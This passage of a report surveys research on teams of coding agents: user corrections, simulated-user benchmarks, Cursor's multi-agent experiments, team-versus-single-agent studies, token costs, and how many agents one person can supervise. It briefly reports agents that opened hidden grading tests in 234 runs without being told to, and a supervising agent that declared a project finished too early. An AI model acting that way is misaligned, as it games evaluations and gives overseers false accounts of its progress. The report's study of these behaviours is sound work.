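The researchers labeled the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were technical bugs, and another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. An agent could likewise fail to follow an instruction such as "Keep the existing API" if several other corrections came after it. About 12% of the labels were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault in the benchmark, not the agent.

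These results support writing down requirements at the start when the user already knows them, but they aren't evidence that corrections do harm. To test that, the researchers would have to give an agent the same vague request with no further messages. That agent would probably do even worse.

*SWE-Together*, which takes 48 of its 109 tasks from *SWE-chat*, measures how much correction different agents need. After each turn, a simulated user decides whether to speak, based on what the original user wanted. The simulated user cannot interrupt a turn, so the benchmark covers pushback after a turn but not steering during one.

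Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections, with a mild hint counting as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax 2.7, the weakest of the seven models, succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. Across all seven, the correlation between success rate and number of corrections was −0.92, so the more capable models needed less help. This correlation doesn't show how much the corrections improved the results, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct.

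Both benchmarks also depend on how realistically their simulated users behave. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested this in *SWE-WhatIf* with 89 recorded sessions in which a real user had objected to something the agent did. They replayed each session with one agent instructed to repeat what the user had objected to and another instructed to avoid it. If the simulated user is realistic, the second agent should get better results or need fewer messages.

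With the simulated user from *SWE-INTERACT*, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won 50.6% of the comparisons, no better than chance. With the *SWE-Together* user, it won 55.6%, which was not statistically significant. In 96% of replays, the *SWE-Together* user also let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, so the benchmark may undercount the corrections that real users would make. Kim and colleagues built a simulated user around what the person wanted and what had prompted each request, and with that user the agent won 66.3%.

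In a comparison of five models on 58 tasks, GPT-6 Sol ranked first when none of the user's requests depended on something that happened during the work, but fourth when some of them did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from fourth to first. Each model attempted each task only once, and the two groups contained 35 and 23 tasks, so the exact ranks are uncertain. Still, a model that does best with complete instructions may not be the best choice for someone who expects to correct it along the way.

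## Whether agents can divide coding work and join it up again

A user can fix a single agent's mistake by correcting that agent, but in an agent team, two agents may each do their own part well and still produce code that doesn't work together.

Suppose two agents are writing a program that keeps customer records. One writes the code that saves records, and puts them in a list. The other writes the code that finds records, and assumes they are in a dictionary, which lets a program look up each record by customer number. Each agent tests its half with data in the form it expects, and every test passes. When someone joins the halves, the program can't find the records. A user who had watched either agent from start to finish would have seen reasonable code and no failing tests.

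Human programmers usually avoid this by agreeing on the format beforehand or by talking as they work. Agents can do both, but neither reliably, and how people organize a team makes a large difference.

### Cursor's experiments with hundreds of agents

In January 2026 Cursor reported on agent teams far larger than the three to five workers Anthropic suggests. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes several ways the company tried organizing them.

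At first all the agents had equal status. They shared one file that showed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and the others had to wait. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Some agents also crashed while holding the lock, or changed the file without locking it. Carlini's 16 agents had avoided this kind of queue by claiming each task with a separate file.

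Cursor then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file, and an agent's change failed only if another agent had changed the file since the first agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents now chose small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. No agent was responsible for the whole project, and solving a hard problem in a browser means changing many files, which is likely to conflict with other agents' work.

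The third design gave agents different roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks. Each worker carried out one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Agents organized this way spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. The line count shows that the agents could keep working on one project, but it doesn't measure the quality of the browser, and Lin expected the code to have imperfections.

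The roles helped because a planner could assign a hard task to a worker, and workers no longer had to negotiate, but the design needed adjusting. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that an early version had to wait for its slowest worker and couldn't change its plan mid-cycle. Cursor next tried having one agent plan, supervise, review and merge. That agent sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early. In the final design, planners write no code and can hand part of their area to another planner. Workers send back a report that includes any concerns. Cursor dropped the judge along the way because agents had become reasonably good at following instructions to the end.

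Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, and let the workers merge their own. At its peak the system produced about 1,000 commits an hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because one small error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way.

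In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle merge conflicts themselves, but by July Lin described them as bad at it, because they tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares Cursor's old system with a new one on the task of rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and Cursor paused it. In the new system, a neutral agent steps in only when changes collide, whereas the integrator had to handle all the work. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

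The old system also repeated the list-and-dictionary problem on a larger scale. Planners that had no information about each other built the same thing in different ways, and the project ended up with three SQL packages. Cursor now tells planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two parts of the plan decide the same question. Agents record these decisions in shared documents that the code refers to.

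With Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of a hidden test suite in four hours and eventually all of it. But Cursor changed many things at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Cursor also ran two models on their own but graded those runs only informally. The experiments therefore show that some teams work much better than others, but not that a team works better than one agent.

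### Why controlled studies disagree

Several studies have compared a team with a single agent on the same tasks, and their results seem to conflict. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) found a large loss from dividing the work. The study used 51 small Python classes, each a set of functions that work on shared data. Two agents wrote alternate functions of each class, and a program then joined the text. Neither agent could communicate with the other or see the code that sets up the shared data. Chacón Sartori also told one agent to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries.

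With a full specification, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 4 passed 88.6% of the tests and a pair of agents passed 58.2%. With only the functions' names and inputs, the single agent passed 55.8% and the pair 24.6%. Across two Claude models and four levels of detail, the pair scored 25 to 39 percentage points lower than the single agent. More detailed specifications improved the pair's results, but even with full specifications it scored 25 to 30 points lower.

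Clashes were more likely in this experiment than in ordinary work. The single agent could see how the class set up its data and had no instruction to prefer lists or dictionaries. In a further test, Chacón Sartori let both members of the pair see the setup code, and the gap fell to 17.6 points when the specifications were full. The pair still had opposite instructions about data structures, which probably explains part of the remaining gap.

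Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, found gains from a system, CAID. Its lead works out which parts of the project depend on which, and assigns a part only after everything it depends on is in the main copy. Each worker has its own worktree and runs the relevant tests before submitting its changes. If the changes conflict with the main copy, the same worker fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

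Geng and Neubig had CAID write 16 Python libraries from skeleton code and write code to reproduce 20 research papers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a team instead of a single agent raised the average score from 53.1% to 59.1% on the libraries and from 57.2% to 63.3% on the papers. MiniMax 2.5 gained the most, 14.7 points on the libraries and 25.6 on the papers. Working alone, it had scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers, so almost any usable code from the team improved its score on those.

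The two studies tested models of roughly the same generation, so the models probably don't explain why the results conflict. A more likely reason is that the agents had different access to each other's work. A CAID worker that starts after another has finished can open the merged code and see that the records are in a list. If it still expects a dictionary, a test may fail while there is time to fix the mismatch. In Chacón Sartori's main experiment, nobody looked at the joined program before the final tests.

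Agents don't get the same help from messages alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two compatible features to build that affected overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time but worked in separate containers, and the researchers merged their changes at the end. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features.

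Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what values the code should use. Khatua and colleagues closely read 50 failed runs and found that the most common cause, in 42% of them, was that one agent had clearly explained its plan but the other didn't account for that work. An agent also couldn't check a partner's claim to have finished work, because it had no access to the partner's copy of the code.

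CAID's teams also did more work than the single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team took an average of 313 steps per library, compared with 85 for one agent. Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200, which helped little and sometimes lowered the score. But a higher limit doesn't make an agent use the extra steps to check its work.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this explanation with newer models. Codex wrote whole programs, either as a single agent or as a lead agent that could start up to 20 subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points and cost several times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

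Subagents helped more on hard tasks. In one such task, agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original program for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests, while one with subagents reached 77%. When Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to test the original program thoroughly before writing code, it reached 75%. Most of the team's advantage on this task could therefore come from more thorough testing, which a single agent can also do. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added two percentage points.

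| Study | Main models | What agents could see of each other's work | How the parts came together | Team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chacón Sartori | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nothing | A program joined the text once | 25 to 30 points lower with full specifications |
| Khatua and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Messages only | One merge at the end | About half the success rate |
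| Geng and Neubig | Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax 2.5, GLM 4.7 | Code already merged | Repeated merges, with tests before each | About 4 to 26 points higher |
| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | Files in a shared directory | The lead combined the work | 1 to 5 points higher on random tasks |

These results suggest that agents can join their work if they can see and test the combined program while working. They are weaker evidence that dividing the work improves the code. Lyu and colleagues found two other benefits on hard tasks. Agents that started with an empty context made faster early progress than one that kept adding to a long conversation, and teams wrote code in more, smaller files. But a single agent can also restart with an empty context and split its code into files. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) cites a comparison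 of 260 team configurations that supports a similar conclusion and suggests that the benefits of teams could shrink as individual agents improve.

### Pairs of agents and the messages between them

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a project may not speed it up, because the need for coordination grows as each person's share of the work shrinks. If every person has to coordinate with every other, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who must coordinate, so a team of four has 6 pairs and a team of sixteen has 120.

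Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, tested whether agent teams behave this way. They recorded every message and most of the file activity in 1,902 runs of small Python tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one kind of task, each agent held part of a specification and the team had to combine the parts. In the other, each agent wrote one or more steps of a chain where every step used the previous step's output.

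At first, the number of messages did grow almost with the square of the team's size. Many were introductions, however, and most pairs exchanged few messages afterward. Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as regular partners if either had sent the other at least two messages. In teams of eight, where an agent could have up to seven regular partners, it had about three when working on a chain and 5.5 when working on the divided specification. Brooks's argument depends on everyone needing to coordinate with everyone else, which was nearly true of the divided specification but not of the chain.

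On a chain of 16 steps, teams of eight sent an average of 47.0 messages and teams of 16 sent 46.8. The teams of 16 mostly wrote to the whole team rather than to individual agents, and their average member had only 0.28 regular partners.

Communication can still take more work in a larger team, because a message to the whole team has many readers. Teams of eight sent about 12 such messages, each to seven other agents, and about 35 to individuals, for roughly 120 deliveries. Teams of 16 sent 34, each to 15 others, and about 12 to individuals, for roughly 520 deliveries. If every agent reads everything it receives, the amount of reading more than quadruples when the team doubles in size. Brooks's problem then shows up in the amount of text in the agents' context windows rather than in the number of messages they send.

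#### Naming a leader

Destefanis and Aste also told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator. The other agents didn't send it more of their messages, and the teams were no more successful. In a later set of runs, teams of eight agents had to deal with two contradictory versions of a rule. Teams with a named coordinator succeeded in 69 of 93 runs, and teams without one in 69 of 91.

At Cursor, by contrast, planners made a large difference, but the software gave them control over the tasks, and workers reported back to them. Destefanis and Aste added only a sentence to one agent's instructions and didn't tell the rest of the team. They point out that their result applies to a leader in name only, and that a team whose messages had to pass through the leader might behave differently.

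#### A rule that nobody owned

One failure involved an eight-step program for calculating invoices. The step that calculated tax had to pass on the exact amount, and the last step had to round every figure once. Rounding earlier can change the total. If three items each carry 0.4 cents of tax, rounding them separately gives zero, while rounding their sum of 1.2 cents gives one cent.

Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. In those teams, one agent wrote both the tax step and the last step, so it knew both halves of the rule. In teams of eight, different agents wrote these two steps, and all ten runs failed on rounding. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled how to do it. Each of the two steps was correct by itself, so neither agent had a failing test to investigate.

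#### How much results vary

Destefanis and Aste collected part of their data twice with identical instructions. On the chain, the two sets of runs agreed closely. On the divided specification, 13 of 27 comparisons differed significantly, and in one of them the average number of messages was 31.4 the first time and 2.0 the second. The differences were largest where the agents had the most freedom to organize themselves. A single run, however good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about a way of organizing a team, and even ten runs left a margin of error of about 30 percentage points on a success rate.

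In 234 of the original runs, agents found and opened the hidden tests used to grade them, although nobody had told them to look. Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important comparisons without giving agents access to those tests, and again found that naming a coordinator made no difference. The counts of 69 successes come from these repeated runs.

### Where to divide the work

The best place to divide a program isn't always obvious from its structure. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of organizing agents on MSEval, a benchmark of ten web projects. In some teams each agent built a complete feature, from the database to the screen, while in others each agent specialized in one technical layer, such as the server code.

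Teams divided by feature scored 82.4 out of 100 on a system for managing a company's equipment, while teams divided by layer scored 57.2. Lending out a laptop requires changes to the database, the permissions and the screen, so in a team divided by layer no agent was responsible for making the whole process work. One broken part can also stop other agents' correct code from working. In one run, a single fault caused up to 14 later checks to fail.

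DeepSeek v4 Pro's score on a messaging app ranged from 43.0 to 89.9 depending on how the agents were organized. It scored lowest when agents proposed changes for others to review, and highest when an architect, two programmers and a tester worked almost entirely one after another. Organization mattered less for GPT-5.5, whose best scores under the ten arrangements ranged from 86 to 96. Ren and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

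The number of agents matters too. In one of Geng and Neubig's examples, four workers building a simulation library worked in separate files, and their code passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight workers, the lead assigned functions in the same file to several of them, and the pass rate fell to 44.3%. On another library, one CAID run scored 8.7% and another scored 34.3%. The main difference was that the lead in the weaker run never assigned anyone to a file that much of the library depended on.

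Work therefore divides well when each agent can have its own files or a complete feature, when the agents know in advance what passes between the parts, and when tests can check the combined program. The translation of Bun met these conditions because the old program already provided the design. Work divides badly when every agent needs the same file or has to solve the same problem first, as Carlini's agents found with the Linux kernel. Extra agents also help little with a long series of steps that each need the previous step's finished code.

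#### What a person can fix

A person can settle a shared rule before the agents start. In the customer program, one sentence telling both agents to store records in a dictionary would remove the disagreement. For the invoice program, the user could put the complete rounding rule in both briefings or give both steps to the same agent. The agents had the information they needed and many chances to share it, but none had the authority to decide.

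Chacón Sartori's results support telling agents what was decided instead of warning them about the conflict. In one experiment, a third agent tried to combine two incompatible halves of the code. Its code passed 52.7% of the tests when it had a bare specification, with or without a list of the conflicts, and 88.9% when it had a full specification. The agent was free to rewrite the code, so it may have succeeded by redoing much of the work as a single agent. Still, it needed to know which data structure was right, and the list of conflicts didn't include that.

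A person can also correct the lead. In CAID's weaker run, someone who knew the library and read the assignments might have noticed that no worker had the essential file. One message to the lead would have been enough to get it assigned. Watching the workers would have been less useful, since each was making progress on its own file. Neither Geng and Neubig nor the other controlled studies tested this kind of help, so we don't know how often people would spot such a gap.

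People at Cursor made corrections of this sort between runs. The first version of the browser had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin attributes to the original instructions, not to the agents. The agents also used outside libraries for parts they could have written themselves, until Cursor listed the libraries they weren't allowed to use. Lin found that agents follow poor instructions as faithfully as good ones, and a large team can build a lot on a poor instruction before anyone reads the result.

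Nobody can settle every shared decision in advance when planners keep creating new tasks. In Cursor's newer system, a person can find the decisions that several agents depend on in the design documents, without reading all the code. In the customer program, a user who read the entry "records are stored in a list" would know what to change and which agents needed to know.

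## What agent teams cost in tokens, money and time

Anthropic warns that a team's token use grows in proportion to the number of active workers, and that a single session is better value for routine tasks. In most measurements, teams cost more than a single agent, although a few teams have cost less.

### Where the extra tokens go

Because the harness sends the model the whole context at every step, the total input depends on how long the context grows as well as on the number of steps. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and project files, and each step adds 1,000. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the summaries a harness makes when the context window fills up. Over 100 steps, the model processes about 7 million input tokens. If four agents could split the job perfectly into 25 steps each, the total would be 3.2 million, because each context would stay shorter.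 But if each agent needed another 25 steps to learn the project and deal with the others' work, the total would be 8.9 million.

Agents spend some of those extra steps getting oriented. A Claude Code worker doesn't see the lead's conversation, so it may have to reread files the lead has already read. Carlini reports that his agents, which started every session with an empty context, spent significant time orienting themselves. Messages also add input for every agent that receives them, as they did in Destefanis and Aste's larger teams.

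Agents also repeat work when it is divided badly. In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had agents write 28 Python projects. Giving each file its own agent cost 44% more than using a single agent on a set of small projects and 60% more on a set of larger ones. The agents made incompatible assumptions about each other's files and had to rewrite code, and they passed only one to three percentage points more of the tests. When each agent instead got a group of closely related files, the team cost 28% less than the single agent on the small projects and 35% less on the larger ones, and passed 11 and 14 points more of the tests, respectively. All these agents ran on gpt-5-mini, a small 2025 model, so a stronger single agent might be harder to beat.

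Agent teams also have to merge their work. In Geng and Neubig's CAID teams, the workers wrote code at the same time but merged it one after another. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these teams cost an average of $8.10 per library, compared with $1.90 for a single agent. On eight of the libraries, the researchers also had the lead review every round of work. The pass rate was 60.2%, compared with 55.1% when workers checked their own code, but the average running time was 61 minutes instead of 37.

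### Cached input

Most of a model's input at each step repeats its input from the step before. Providers can cache the processed text and charge much less to reuse it, so the token count is a poor guide to the bill. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for GPT-5.6 Sol of $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. An agent that sends a context of 100,000 tokens 50 times uses 5 million input tokens, which would cost $20 at full price but about $2.40 if everything after the first reading came from the cache.

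A team can lose part of this discount. A Claude Code worker's cache lasts five minutes by default, so if the worker waits longer than that for another agent's code, its context may have to be processed and stored again. At the prices Samway and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.7, that costs about 63 cents per 100,000 tokens, compared with 5 cents to read them from the cache.

Researchers also count tokens in different ways. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) includes repeated and cached input in its totals, which can make a fairly cheap run look very large. Runs with the same token count can also differ in price. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent's tokens cost $9.77 per million and a simpler system's cost $2.68, so the agent's run cost 3.7 times as much on the same token budget.

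### Teams and single agents on 200 tasks

Samway and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, measured costs in dollars on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks based on programs ranging from small command-line utilities to the video tool FFmpeg. In each task, the agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not its source code. It has to run the program to find out what it does, then write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the new program.

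In the teams, a lead agent divided the task among workers, normally no more than five. Each worker saw only its own assignment and reported back when it finished. Some leads waited for these reports, while others kept working. The researchers also compared brief instructions, which left the method to the agent, with detailed ones that told it to plan, write the code, and then verify it. Team leads given the detailed instructions were to use workers in all three stages.

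The table shows averages over three runs in which every agent was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Arrangement | Instructions | Score out of 100 | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Brief | 52.1 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| Team, lead keeps working | Brief | 55.9 | $0.91 | 2.6 |
| Team, lead waits | Brief | 61.8 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| Single agent | Detailed | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Team, lead keeps working | Detailed | 63.2 | $2.55 | 7.6 |
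| Team, lead waits | Detailed | 63.1 | $2.29 | 9.5 |

Every team scored higher than the single agent with the same kind of instructions, but Samway and colleagues summarize the teams' cost as three to seven times the single agent's. Better instructions also helped the single agent, which then scored slightly higher than the cheapest team in the table for less than half the price.

To compare ways of spending money, the researchers calculate how much each team gains per additional dollar:

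efficiency = (team score − single-agent score) / (team cost − single-agent cost)

In an invented example, a single agent scores 50 on the whole benchmark for $100 and a team scores 60 for $500. The team gains 10 points for an extra $400, or 2.5 points per $100. A second team that scores 56 for $200 gains 6 points for an extra $100. The second team is more cost-efficient, but someone who needs a score of 60 still has to pay for the first.

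In the real experiment, the team with detailed instructions and a waiting lead gained 1.4 points per $100. Switching the single agent from brief to detailed instructions gained 5.6 points for about $28 over the 200 tasks, or roughly 20 points per $100. On this benchmark, it therefore makes sense to improve a single agent's brief instructions before paying for workers.

### Why parallel work may not be faster

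All the teams in the table took longer than the single agent, partly because they did much more work. With the detailed instructions, they made about 118 to 140 tool calls per task, compared with 22 for the single agent. A lead that waits for reports is also idle until its slowest worker finishes. With brief instructions, letting the lead keep working saved about four minutes, but it often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers were done, and the score fell by six points. The detailed instructions told the lead to collect every report first, which prevented the drop in score but also lost much of the time saved.

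The order of the work also sets a limit. If six files take ten minutes each and don't depend on each other, six agents can write them in ten minutes. If every file needs the one before it, six agents take an hour, just like one agent, plus the time for handing over. Yang and colleagues express the trade-off as

T = W + αC

where W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence, C is the amount of information that agents have to pass to each other, and α sets how much that communication counts. Giving one agent several related files reduces C, but it can increase W because the agent writes them one at a time.

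On Yang and colleagues' smaller projects, using one agent per file took 806 seconds on average, about the same as a single agent's 800. Grouping related files cut this to 442 seconds. On the larger projects, Claude Code's agent teams took a quarter of the single agent's time but passed the fewest tests, 16.3% compared with 20.1%. But Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code with gpt-5-mini, so the result may not apply to teams running on Claude models.

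Teams can save a lot of time on a long job with plenty of independent work. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave different numbers of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours for the hardest ProgramBench tasks. On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the hidden tests by the half-hour check. Eight agents took 90 minutes to get that far, and a single agent had not done so after two hours. The final scores were 33.9% for the single agent, 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024.

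The paper reports no costs, but its schedule for starting the agents allows a rough estimate of agent time. If each agent worked from its start until the deadline, the team of 128 used about 700 agent-hours and the team of 1,024 about 4,800. On that estimate, the first 17 points took about 700 agent-hours and the last four took about 4,100 more.

### Which workers are worth paying for

Samway and colleagues also tested teams whose workers helped with only one stage. In the planning teams, workers ran the original program and investigated its behavior, and the lead wrote and checked all the code. The planning team whose lead waited for its workers scored 63.4 at $1.12 per task, about the same score as the team that used workers throughout, at half the cost. This planning team gained 3.8 points per $100, while teams that used workers for a different stage gained at most 2.4.

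Planning was so valuable partly because nobody had told the agents what the program did. On Commit0, where agents start with an outline of the code and all the tests, workers who wrote code generally helped more, although 16 libraries are too few for a firm conclusion. Adding many separate functions to a well-documented project is probably more like Commit0.

Cheap models made good planners. Input to GPT-5.6 Luna costs a twentieth as much as input to Sol. A team with Luna planners and a Sol lead that kept working achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its additional cost. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team cost more than a single Sol agent and scored about 56, compared with the single agent's 57.7. Apparently a strong lead can use a weak worker's findings, but a weak worker's code becomes part of the program. The lead's ability also mattered, since a team with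 Luna planners and a lead running on the mid-priced model Terra scored at most 51.6, well below Sol alone.

With a waiting lead, Luna planners had an efficiency of 51 points per extra $100, about 13 times that of Sol planners. This figure is very sensitive to small changes in cost, because the team cost only about two cents more per task than the single agent. If the team cost one cent more per task, the figure would fall to roughly 36; if it cost one cent less, the figure would rise to roughly 90.

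The researchers then fixed the number of Luna workers at 2, 4, 8 or 16. Adding planners kept improving the results, and with 16 of them the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Adding programmers or testers beyond four didn't help. The researchers ran each team size only once, but their records of what the workers did help explain the difference. Each planner ran the original program about seven times, so larger teams of planners gathered more information. Additional programmers only divided the same plan into smaller pieces. They rarely edited the same file, but Luna's share of the edits rose from 54% with two workers to 85% with 16, while the lead's final check still ran the original program five or six times, whether it was combining two pieces or 16.

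Messages between running agents didn't improve the results either. All-Sol teams scored about the same with and without them, and all-Luna teams scored 4 to 7 points lower with them. About half of the messages Luna workers tried to send failed, usually because the format was wrong or the recipient didn't exist.

Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about twice as much as a single Haiku agent and scored the same or lower. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely started worker agents unless it had detailed instructions.

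### The equal-budget objection

A team that costs three times as much as a single agent also uses far more computation, and the single agent might do as well with the same budget. Samway and colleagues didn't match budgets, so their results don't show whether it would. The objection dates back to at least 2025, when Anthropic, which had built a multi-agent system for research, argued that much of the apparent advantage of such systems came from extra computation.

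*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested the objection on questions that require combining several facts. It gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. The single agent generally did at least as well as any team, except at the smallest budget, which left almost no room for reasoning.

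They also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team's agents make from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes, so an agent that used its whole context perfectly would lose nothing by working alone.

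Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent loses track of what it has read in a long context. Their argument also fits coding less well than question answering, because a worker that runs a program can learn something that wasn't in any agent's context. A single agent could run the program too, but it may stop before it has learned enough.

Few studies have tested the objection on code. At equal cost, Lyu and colleagues' single agent at least matched their teams on randomly chosen tasks. Geng and Neubig gave their single agent a higher step limit, but it could still stop early. Zhan and colleagues addressed early stopping by telling their single agent to look for new work whenever it stopped, until six hours were over. It averaged 19.3% on five hard tasks, compared with 28.8% for a team of 128 agents, which had the same amount of time but could use far more computation.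 For code written with a proof that it is correct, *WybeCoder* (2026) found that dividing the work helped Gemini 3, but that GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better as single agents.

Extra computation therefore probably explains most of what teams gain on ordinary coding tasks. This objection to teams is weaker under a deadline, because a single agent works through its steps one at a time and can use only so much computation before the deadline.

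A user could also try a single agent first and start a team only if it fails. Geng and Neubig advise against this for long projects. In their tests on research papers with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running both cost $9.70 per paper and scored 66.8%, compared with $6.50 and 63.3% for the team alone. But the $9.70 includes both attempts for every paper. A user with good tests would know when the first attempt had succeeded and wouldn't need to pay for the second.

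### The C compiler, line by line

Carlini's agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000 in total. For 100,000 lines of code, that is about 20 cents and 21,400 tokens per line. The model wrote 1,400 of those tokens and read the rest. That is still far more than a line of code contains, because agents also write commands, notes and code that they later replace.

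Carlini doesn't explain how he counted tokens, and his total may be incomplete. At the prices Samway and colleagues list for the later Claude Opus 4.7, this many tokens would cost $13,500 without caching discounts. If Opus 4.6 had the same prices, his total probably leaves out some input, most likely what the model read from the cache.

In SWE-chat, vibe coding cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines. The compiler cost about seven times as much per line, but the difference isn't necessarily all due to using a team. A compiler is harder to write than much of the software in SWE-chat. Carlini's average includes all the failed attempts, while SWE-chat's median barely reflects how much the most expensive sessions cost, and the dataset mostly lacks sessions whose code the user threw away. SWE-chat can also count a line again if someone rewrites it in a later session, whereas Carlini counted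 only the finished compiler.

The programming language also affects how many tokens agents use. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) notes that the language in which agents use the most tokens may not be the one with the longest programs. Differences between tasks can also make teams look more token-efficient than single agents. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which isn't about coding, single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams because most of them had a more demanding type of task.

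### The person's time

Token costs don't include the time of the person who sets up the work and deals with the results. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists supervision, correction, rework and maintenance among the costs an organization would have to add to tell whether an agent was worth using. Carlini doesn't report how many hours he spent on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. If he had spent 80 hours at $100 an hour, both invented figures, his time would have added $8,000, or 8 cents per line. He says the $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

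On small tasks, a person's time can easily cost more than the tokens. Samway and colleagues' planning team with a waiting lead cost 74 cents more per task than the single agent with detailed instructions, which is the price of 27 seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour. The team also took about two minutes longer, so a developer who waited for it would lose more than $3 of time. If the developer did something else in the meantime, the team would pay for itself by saving the developer half a minute of corrections. For a company that runs thousands of such tasks with nobody waiting, the price of the tokens matters much more.

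## How many agents one person can supervise

A developer who starts a second agent while the first is working gets more done only if both can work unattended for a while. Each agent eventually finishes, asks a question or goes wrong, and then needs attention from the same person. Robotics researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s, and their formula is still a simple way to estimate how many agents one person can handle.

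### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person last paid attention to it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the person then needs to get it going again. Fan-out is

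(neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

which is the same as neglect time divided by interaction effort, plus one.

Suppose a coding agent can work for 12 minutes unattended and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 12/4 + 1, or 4 agents. The person spends 4 minutes on each agent in turn and returns to the first just as its 12 minutes run out. If the person also needs 2 minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing and see what has changed, interaction effort rises to 6 minutes and fan-out falls to 3.

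Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction effort into four parts: choosing which robot to help, regaining the context, planning what the robot should do, and turning that plan into an instruction. They suspect that regaining context does the most to limit fan-out, however capable the robots are. Choosing and regaining context also take longer when there are more robots, so each additional robot helps less. If attention took four minutes plus half a minute for each agent being run (an invented figure), fan-out for the 12-minute agents would be just over three. Doubling their unattended time to 24 minutes would raise it to slightly under five, compared with seven if attention stayed fixed at four minutes.

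A longer run may not help if it leaves more to check. An agent that works for an hour and then needs 20 minutes of attention has a fan-out of four, the same as the 12-minute agent.

#### Queues and careless attention

The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time, and only when the person is free. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) describes these as ideal conditions, in which the operator switches from one robot to the next in sequence and false alarms don't count.

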